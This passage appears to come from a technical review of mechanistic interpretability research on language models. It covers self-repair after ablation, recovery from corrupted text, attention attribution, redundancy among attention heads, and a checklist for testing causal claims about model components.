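$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda ,$$

and lines fitted at three doses predicted two further ones with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 directions. In 52 of these it was negative, so the direction worked against the core's signal and worked against it less as the signal faded. One such neuron in Gemma-2 9B opposed the right verdict by 2.1 logits in the intact model and supported it by 3.9 at the most extreme dose.

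The straight lines suggest that the response seen after deletion also operates across the model's natural range of activations. A component that switched on only after the signal was lost would give a flat line followed by a rise. The later components still partly compensate for the loss of the core neurons, but explaining this doesn't require a separate mechanism that responds only to damage.

In the "Mary" and "John" task, seven of the ten later heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed such a line, all with negative slopes. This is consistent with the observation that backup heads do almost nothing in the intact model. For example, if $\text{own}_r$ is 0.4 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.4, the two terms cancel in ordinary runs, where the dose is 1, so the head's support is 0 and it looks dormant. At a dose of 0, its support is 0.4.

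The evidence covers one main task, read at a single token, and directions chosen for their readable weights, so the ratio of opposing to supporting directions may not hold elsewhere. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the cases the researchers audited. This doesn't contradict the figure of about 30% for deleted heads, because swapping in a value from the opposite statement doesn't remove anything, so the final vector need not shrink and often grew.

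Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that even without intervention, a layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's output in five of seven model families, with an average cosine of about −0.2. This opposition developed during pretraining. When the researchers doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed that output, the next layer wrote partly in the missing direction, most clearly in early layers.

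This looks like a general source of repair, but it can't be the only one, because the pattern is strongest in the first two thirds of the network and is absent from GPT-2, where the "Mary" and "John" backups are best documented. Patrawala and colleagues caution that removing a layer's whole output is an unnatural intervention.

The objection therefore applies to some mechanisms more than others. Repair through the final scale is largely a by-product of deletion, and an experimenter can switch it off. Neurons that erase a head's output and heads that suppress it also work in ordinary runs, so removing their target reveals something true about the model. The backup heads in GPT-2 are an intermediate case, because they copy names in other texts but may never need to replace the name movers in the sentences where researchers study them. They are not just a by-product of normalisation, since Gong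 and colleagues found that freezing it made them easier to identify.

### Recovery from corrupted inputs

Damaging the text instead of an activation avoids part of the problem, because real inputs do contain typing errors and missing words. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained attention-only models with 4 and 10 layers to continue clean number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They then corrupted between 10% and 90% of the numbers. With 40% corrupted, the 10-layer model still gave the right continuation half of the time. They also tested five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on questions with deleted, replaced or misspelled words, or with irrelevant sentences added.

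They copied activations from the clean run into the corrupted one, position by position, to trace the recovery. In the first layer of the 10-layer model, copying at a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of copying at a clean one. By the fourth or fifth layer the clean positions mattered more, and near the end almost all of the effect was at the last position. The same shift occurred in the larger models, at depths that varied with the task. Late layers thus read an answer that earlier layers have built from the undamaged parts of the text.

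Removing four, six or all eight heads of one layer in the small model left accuracy close to normal, averaged over the choice of layer. The researchers conclude that recovery doesn't depend on any particular group of heads within a layer. But the average could hide one layer that matters a great deal, and the test covered only the small model.

Drift in the internal state was a good predictor of whether a model would recover. In the 10-layer model, the last position's activation kept a cosine of about 0.95 with its clean version when the model recovered, and fell to about 0.40 by the final layer when it failed. In the larger models, a probe on the first layer's output distinguished later failures from successes with a score of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance, and it needed no clean version for comparison. Further training the 10-layer model on sequences with half of their numbers corrupted raised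 the corruption it could tolerate from 40% to 90%, with almost no loss in performance on clean sequences.

Garg and Beck describe this recovery as related to self-repair but distinct from it. A number sequence repeats its rule many times, so a model can recover by inferring the rule from the remaining numbers while every head works as usual. Their results show that models can reach the right answer from damaged text, but not that one head compensates for another.

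## Computation spread over many heads, layers and positions

A model that recovers from corrupted text has to gather its answer from many positions, and it often does the same with ordinary text. A late head may copy a name from earlier in the prompt, and a probe may find that name in the head's value vector. But the computation that selects that name over another can happen in a different layer, at a different position or across dozens of other heads.

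### Why a head attended to "Sally"

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completed with "Sally". An earlier Anthropic study had drawn an attribution graph for this prompt, a diagram whose nodes are learned features and whose edges show the influence of one feature on another. The graph had a strong edge from "Sally" features at the name to the output "Sally". That study had frozen the attention weights to keep the influences linear, so its graph showed that "Sally" was copied from the name but not why the model attended there.

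The attention score, the number that enters the softmax, splits into parts much as a logit does. If features with activations $f_r$ and directions $d_r$ approximate the residual stream at each position, the score between reading position $i$ and source position $j$ is, up to a constant factor,

$$x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^\top = \sum_r \sum_s f_r(i)\, f_s(j)\;\, d_r W_{QK}\, d_s^\top + \text{remainder} .$$

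Each term pairs one feature at the reading position with one at the source, and the remainder contains the bias and the reconstruction errors. Kamath and colleagues call this a query-key attribution. In the two-head model, head 1's score of 1.1 comes from a single pair. The second coordinate at the reading position is 1, the first coordinate at the source is 2, and the QK matrix weights their product by 0.55.

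For the heads that copied "Sally", the largest terms suggested two heuristics, attending to any name and attending to the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers then scaled down the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally" in the computation of these heads' attention scores, but not in the input to their value projections. Even so, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

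The aunt-or-uncle information had come from other heads at the position of "Sally", which attended one word back to "Aunt" and recorded that the previous word was a title. The prediction therefore depended on one group of heads at the name and another at the end of the text, and patching at the final position would identify only the second group.

The result was similar when the model answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The older graph showed little more than the copying of "B". Query-key attributions showed that the relevant heads attended more to positions where a "correct answer" feature was active. Kamath and colleagues could not fully trace how that feature arose, because reconstruction errors hid the inputs from other positions.

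Sometimes the value vectors cannot contain the answer. The researchers asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. "Banana" comes before the colour word, so every value vector at "banana" is the same in both prompts, but different heads attended to it from the colour word. The heads that attended when the word was "yellow" wrote a feature for plausible properties, and those that attended when it was "red" wrote a feature for contradictory statements. Changing the colour features in the queries of these heads was enough to turn the model's "Yes" into "No".

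Query-key attributions explain the score of one position, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the others. The researchers had to look for important competing positions by hand.

### Head loadings and the number of paths

To know whose attention to explain, one first has to know which heads carried the influence. Take a source feature $s$ at position $j$ and a target feature $t$ at position $i$, one layer later. Kamath and colleagues define the loading of head $h$ on the edge between them as

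$$L_h = f_s\, f_t\; a^h_{ij}\;\, d_s W_{OV}^h\, d_t^\top .$$

The last factor measures how well the head's OV matrix turns the source direction into the target direction. In the tiny model, suppose the source feature is the first coordinate at position 1, with activation 2, and the target feature is the second coordinate at position 2 after the attention layer, with activation 3. Head 1 has an attention weight of 0.75, and its OV matrix turns one unit of the first coordinate into two units of the second. Its loading is therefore $2 \times 3 \times 0.75 \times 2 = 9$. Head 2's OV matrix maps the first coordinate to zero, so its loading is 0 whatever its attention weight.

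The formula covers features in adjacent layers. Over longer distances, the number of routes explodes. With the attention weights frozen, a signal can pass through any one of the $H$ heads in a layer or skip the layer, so $L$ attention layers offer

$$(H+1)^L$$

routes. With 32 heads and two layers there are 1,089: one skips both layers, 64 use a single head, and 1,024 use a head in each. Ten layers give about $1.5 \times 10^{15}$. A route through several heads can also stop at any position in between, which multiplies the number again. Finding the routes that matter takes a search.

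Kamath and colleagues avoid the search with a method they call checkpointing. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then crosses a single attention layer and splits into one loading per head, a part due to the feed-forward layer, and a part that the residual stream carries forward unchanged. Longer chains of heads become chains of edges. But the feed-forward part is no longer linear, so an edge may describe the model only near the prompt being studied.

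### How many heads it takes

In the experiment on "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to edit the attention scores of roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, chosen for their high loadings. In a model the size of Qwen-3 8B, which has 1,152 heads, that would be 35 to 115 heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed fewer than half as many edits to get the same effect. They suspect self-repair, in which later heads take over attending to the name. If so, more than half of the edits were needed only to prevent this.

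Other behaviours are more concentrated. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, removed heads from three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times, with factual questions as a control. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt type, removing a set of five heads damaged performance on the chosen type much more than on the others. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single head in layer 23 dominated the arithmetic result. However, wider tests showed that removing this head also damaged output unrelated to arithmetic, so a small set of heads can matter a great deal to a task without being specific to it.

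### The same information in several heads

Heads that do different jobs may still hold much of the same information. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) used linear regression to predict one head's query, key or value vectors from those of other heads at the same token. The main tests used about 30,000 tokens of web text, and the measure was $R^2$, the share of the variance that the prediction explains. For keys in Llama-3.1 8B, the results were:

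| Predictors | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| One other head, before training (average) | below 0.05 |
| One other head, after training (median) | 0.57 |
| Three best heads (average) | 0.71 |
| Five best heads (average) | 0.76 |

On school mathematics problems, the median with five heads was about 0.85. The median for one head is less certain because the same paper gives more than one value for it, including about 0.50.

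Chance explains the low value before training. If the inputs vary equally in all 4,096 directions, a random head of width 128 can predict about $128/4{,}096$, or 3%, of another random head's variance. Any predictability above that must come from training. The researchers followed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 through its training and found that the key projections within a layer came to read overlapping parts of the residual stream, while the value projections stayed almost perpendicular to each other.

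Heads with perpendicular projections can still have dependent values. For example, if the second coordinate of the residual stream is always twice the first, the values of a head that reads only the second can be predicted perfectly from those of a head that reads only the first. In all three models the researchers plotted, value vectors became more predictable with more reference heads.

But heads duplicate each other only imperfectly. The researchers stored the keys and values of half the heads in Llama-3.1 8B and rebuilt the others from these by regression. Average accuracy on six sets of mathematics questions fell from 36.8% to 34.8% when they rebuilt only keys, to 32.5% when they rebuilt only values, and to 30.0% when they rebuilt both. The model evidently uses something in the values that regression misses. Heads in later layers were also harder to predict from one another, so they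 duplicate each other less than early heads do. The researchers don't expect that pattern to hold for every model.

In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network. Heads whose value vectors can be predicted from other heads are a good reason for this caution. If a probe can read "the answer is Paris" from one head's value vector, it may read the same from several others, so its success doesn't show which head the model relies on. An $R^2$ of 0.76 for predicting a value vector from other heads doesn't show whether they duplicate a given label, because the label could be in the 24% of variance they don't predict. To test this, an experimenter can subtract the other heads' prediction from the value vector and train the probe on what remains. If the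 probe then fails, the value vector held only a copy of the label.

### When the lens and the output respond differently

Information that many heads relay may also matter for some behaviours and not others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens, tests this in Claude. The researchers used two measures, both based on the weights alone, to choose "broadcast" heads, which would carry lens-readable concepts from one position to another.

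The lens gives a direction $v_m$ in the residual stream for each vocabulary token. The first measure, gain, is the average length of these directions after they pass through a head's OV matrix, divided by the same average for random directions. A head with high gain amplifies the lens directions more than random ones.

A head that turns "France" into "Tuesday" could also have high gain, so the second measure tests whether the head preserves each direction. The researchers ranked every direction $v_n$ in the set by its cosine similarity to the output $v_m W_{OV}$ and noted the rank of the original $v_m$. The score is the average of one divided by this rank, so a direction ranked first contributes 1 and one ranked fourth contributes 0.25. They compared this score with the score for random directions, so that a head that copies everything gets no credit.

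They then ranked all heads in the middle band of layers on both measures and gave each head the worse of its two ranks, so a head that came third for gain and fortieth for copying counted as fortieth. They defined the top 1% as the broadcast heads. When they repeated the procedure with a randomly rotated version of the lens directions, they found no comparable group.

To see what these heads do, the researchers set their outputs to zero at every position and compared the result with zeroing equally many random heads from the same layers:

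| Measure | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the lens's top 25 tokens that stay in the top 25, in the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions where the most likely next token changes | 5% | 2% |

Removing the broadcast heads displaced about eight of the 25 tokens from the list but left 95% of next-token predictions unchanged. Someone looking only at the lens would have expected a much larger change in the output.

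The comparison with random heads supports a weaker version of the researchers' conclusion that broadcast heads act on the readable content more than on the output. Broadcast heads disturbed the list about 2.4 times as much as random heads did (a loss of 0.33 against 0.14) and changed the next token 2.5 times as often. By this measure, the two effects are about equally specific to broadcast heads, and the output is harder for any head to change.

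In another experiment, removing the broadcast heads strongly impaired a behaviour that depends on passing a concept along. The researchers inserted a concept into the model's activations and asked whether the model noticed it. The model reported the concept at a rate of 0.54 normally and 0.09 without the broadcast heads, while removing random heads did not lower the rate. These heads would have looked nearly irrelevant if the researchers had measured only next-token accuracy on ordinary text.

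### When either head is enough, or both are needed

Even with the right behaviour, testing one head at a time can fail completely. Suppose two heads write $x$ and $y$, each 1 when the head has found the relevant fact and 0 otherwise, and a later neuron combines them. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) represents the case where either head is enough with the function $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x - y)$. If both heads are needed, the function is $\max(0,\, x + y - 1)$. The table adds a third case, in which the two contributions add up.

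| Experiment | $x, y$ | Either is enough | Both are needed | They add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact run | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Remove head 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove both heads | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restore head 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Restore both heads | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If either of two heads is enough to produce an output, removing one changes nothing, even though the pair is responsible for the whole output. Restoring one head in a corrupted run also changes nothing if both are needed, because the other is still corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda use such cases to argue that the two directions of patching are not symmetric. Backup heads resemble the first case, though they usually make up for only part of the loss.

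Restoring a late component can also make it look like the only cause. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds when both words are present. In a run on random words, restoring the head's output does not bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring only the neuron's output does, because that output was computed on "Nobel Peace" and already depends on what the head copied. The later the patched activation is in the model, the more of the earlier computation it includes.

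Testing every combination of heads would solve the problem but usually takes too much computation. The heads of Qwen-3 8B, for example, form about 254 million groups of three. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes running both removal and restoration patches on each connection between components and comparing the results. A connection that matters only on removal belongs to a group in which both connections are needed, and one that matters only on restoration belongs to a group in which either is enough. If a connection matters in both tests, its effect adds to those of others.

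Researchers sorted the connections that GPT-2 small uses to choose between "Mary" and "John" into both-are-needed, additive and either-is-enough groups. Removing two connections from a both-are-needed group did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two from an additive group did much more. Removing one connection from an either-is-enough group had little effect, but that is nearly true by definition, since the researchers had put connections there because removing them seemed not to matter. The makeup of the groups is more informative. Either-is-enough groups almost always joined components with the same function, such as several heads that copy names, while both-are-needed groups joined components with different functions.

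Interchangeable components also make the result of an automatic search partly arbitrary. A common method removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal hurts performance. If two connections can replace each other, the search drops whichever it tries first and must then keep the other. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran such a search 75 times on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to continue a repeated sequence, with tokens that ranged from rare to common. The resulting circuits differed in structure, but the models did not appear to handle rare and common tokens by different means. Connections found only for rare tokens also helped with common ones, and in every model but the smallest, a core that most of the circuits shared reached at least 99% of circuit performance.

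The method can detect real differences, since it found circuits that differed in both function and structure in six small models that the researchers trained to follow two different rules. The search did not separate token positions, so the Pythia models could still treat rare words differently at individual positions.

### Checks for a claim about one site

The failures above suggest the following checks for a claim that the value vector at a particular position, read by a particular late head, holds the cause of a prediction.

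1. Look for the same information in other heads, earlier layers and other positions, and test what remains at the site after subtracting what the other heads predict.
2. Change the value while holding the attention weights fixed, then change the weights while holding the values fixed. If only the second matters, the explanation lies in the queries and keys.
3. Remove the site alone and together with likely substitutes, and compare with removing equally many random heads from the same layers.
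4. Repeat the removal with later attention patterns and the final normalisation scale frozen. The difference between the two results is the response of later components.
5. Restore the site in a corrupted run, alone and with likely partners. If it works alone, restore the earlier components that feed it as well, to find out how much of the success it inherited.
6. Measure the behaviour in question directly, since a change in a lens or probe may not reach the output.
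7. Repeat the search for the site with other prompts and another random seed.
8. Move the activation into a prompt that calls for a different answer and see whether the behaviour moves with it.

Quirke shows why the last check needs careful controls. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers about clock times by 1.875, and by at most 0.486 for any other type of prompt. A simple probe could identify the type of prompt from the activations of such sets of heads. Restoring the leading head's activation at the prompt's tokens reversed 82% of the damage from removing it. Based on this evidence, the head seems to hold the requested operation.

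Quirke then copied the head's activation from a prompt that asked for an addition of times into one that asked for a subtraction. This raised the log-probability of the addition's answer by 1.209, but copying from a control prompt that did not change the requested computation raised it by 1.338, so the effect was not specific to addition. None of the eight heads and sets of heads that had passed the first three tests (removal, probing and repair) passed this one. Some of these heads were poor candidates from the start. For example, the leading head for clock times is in the first layer, where value vectors carry no context, so it could pass on the words that name an operation but not the result of any earlier processing.

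A failed transfer is also weaker evidence than a successful one. To check that a similar method could work, Quirke added a known task vector to prompts that left the task open, which raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. The same vector had no effect when the prompt named the opposite task, which is closer to what the transfer tests required. In a small model trained for the purpose, overriding the instruction worked in one of three training runs, the one that had formed a compact representation to move. The full test covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and computation, with 25 questions for each type. Some of these heads may still carry an operation in a form that copying whole activations does not transfer.
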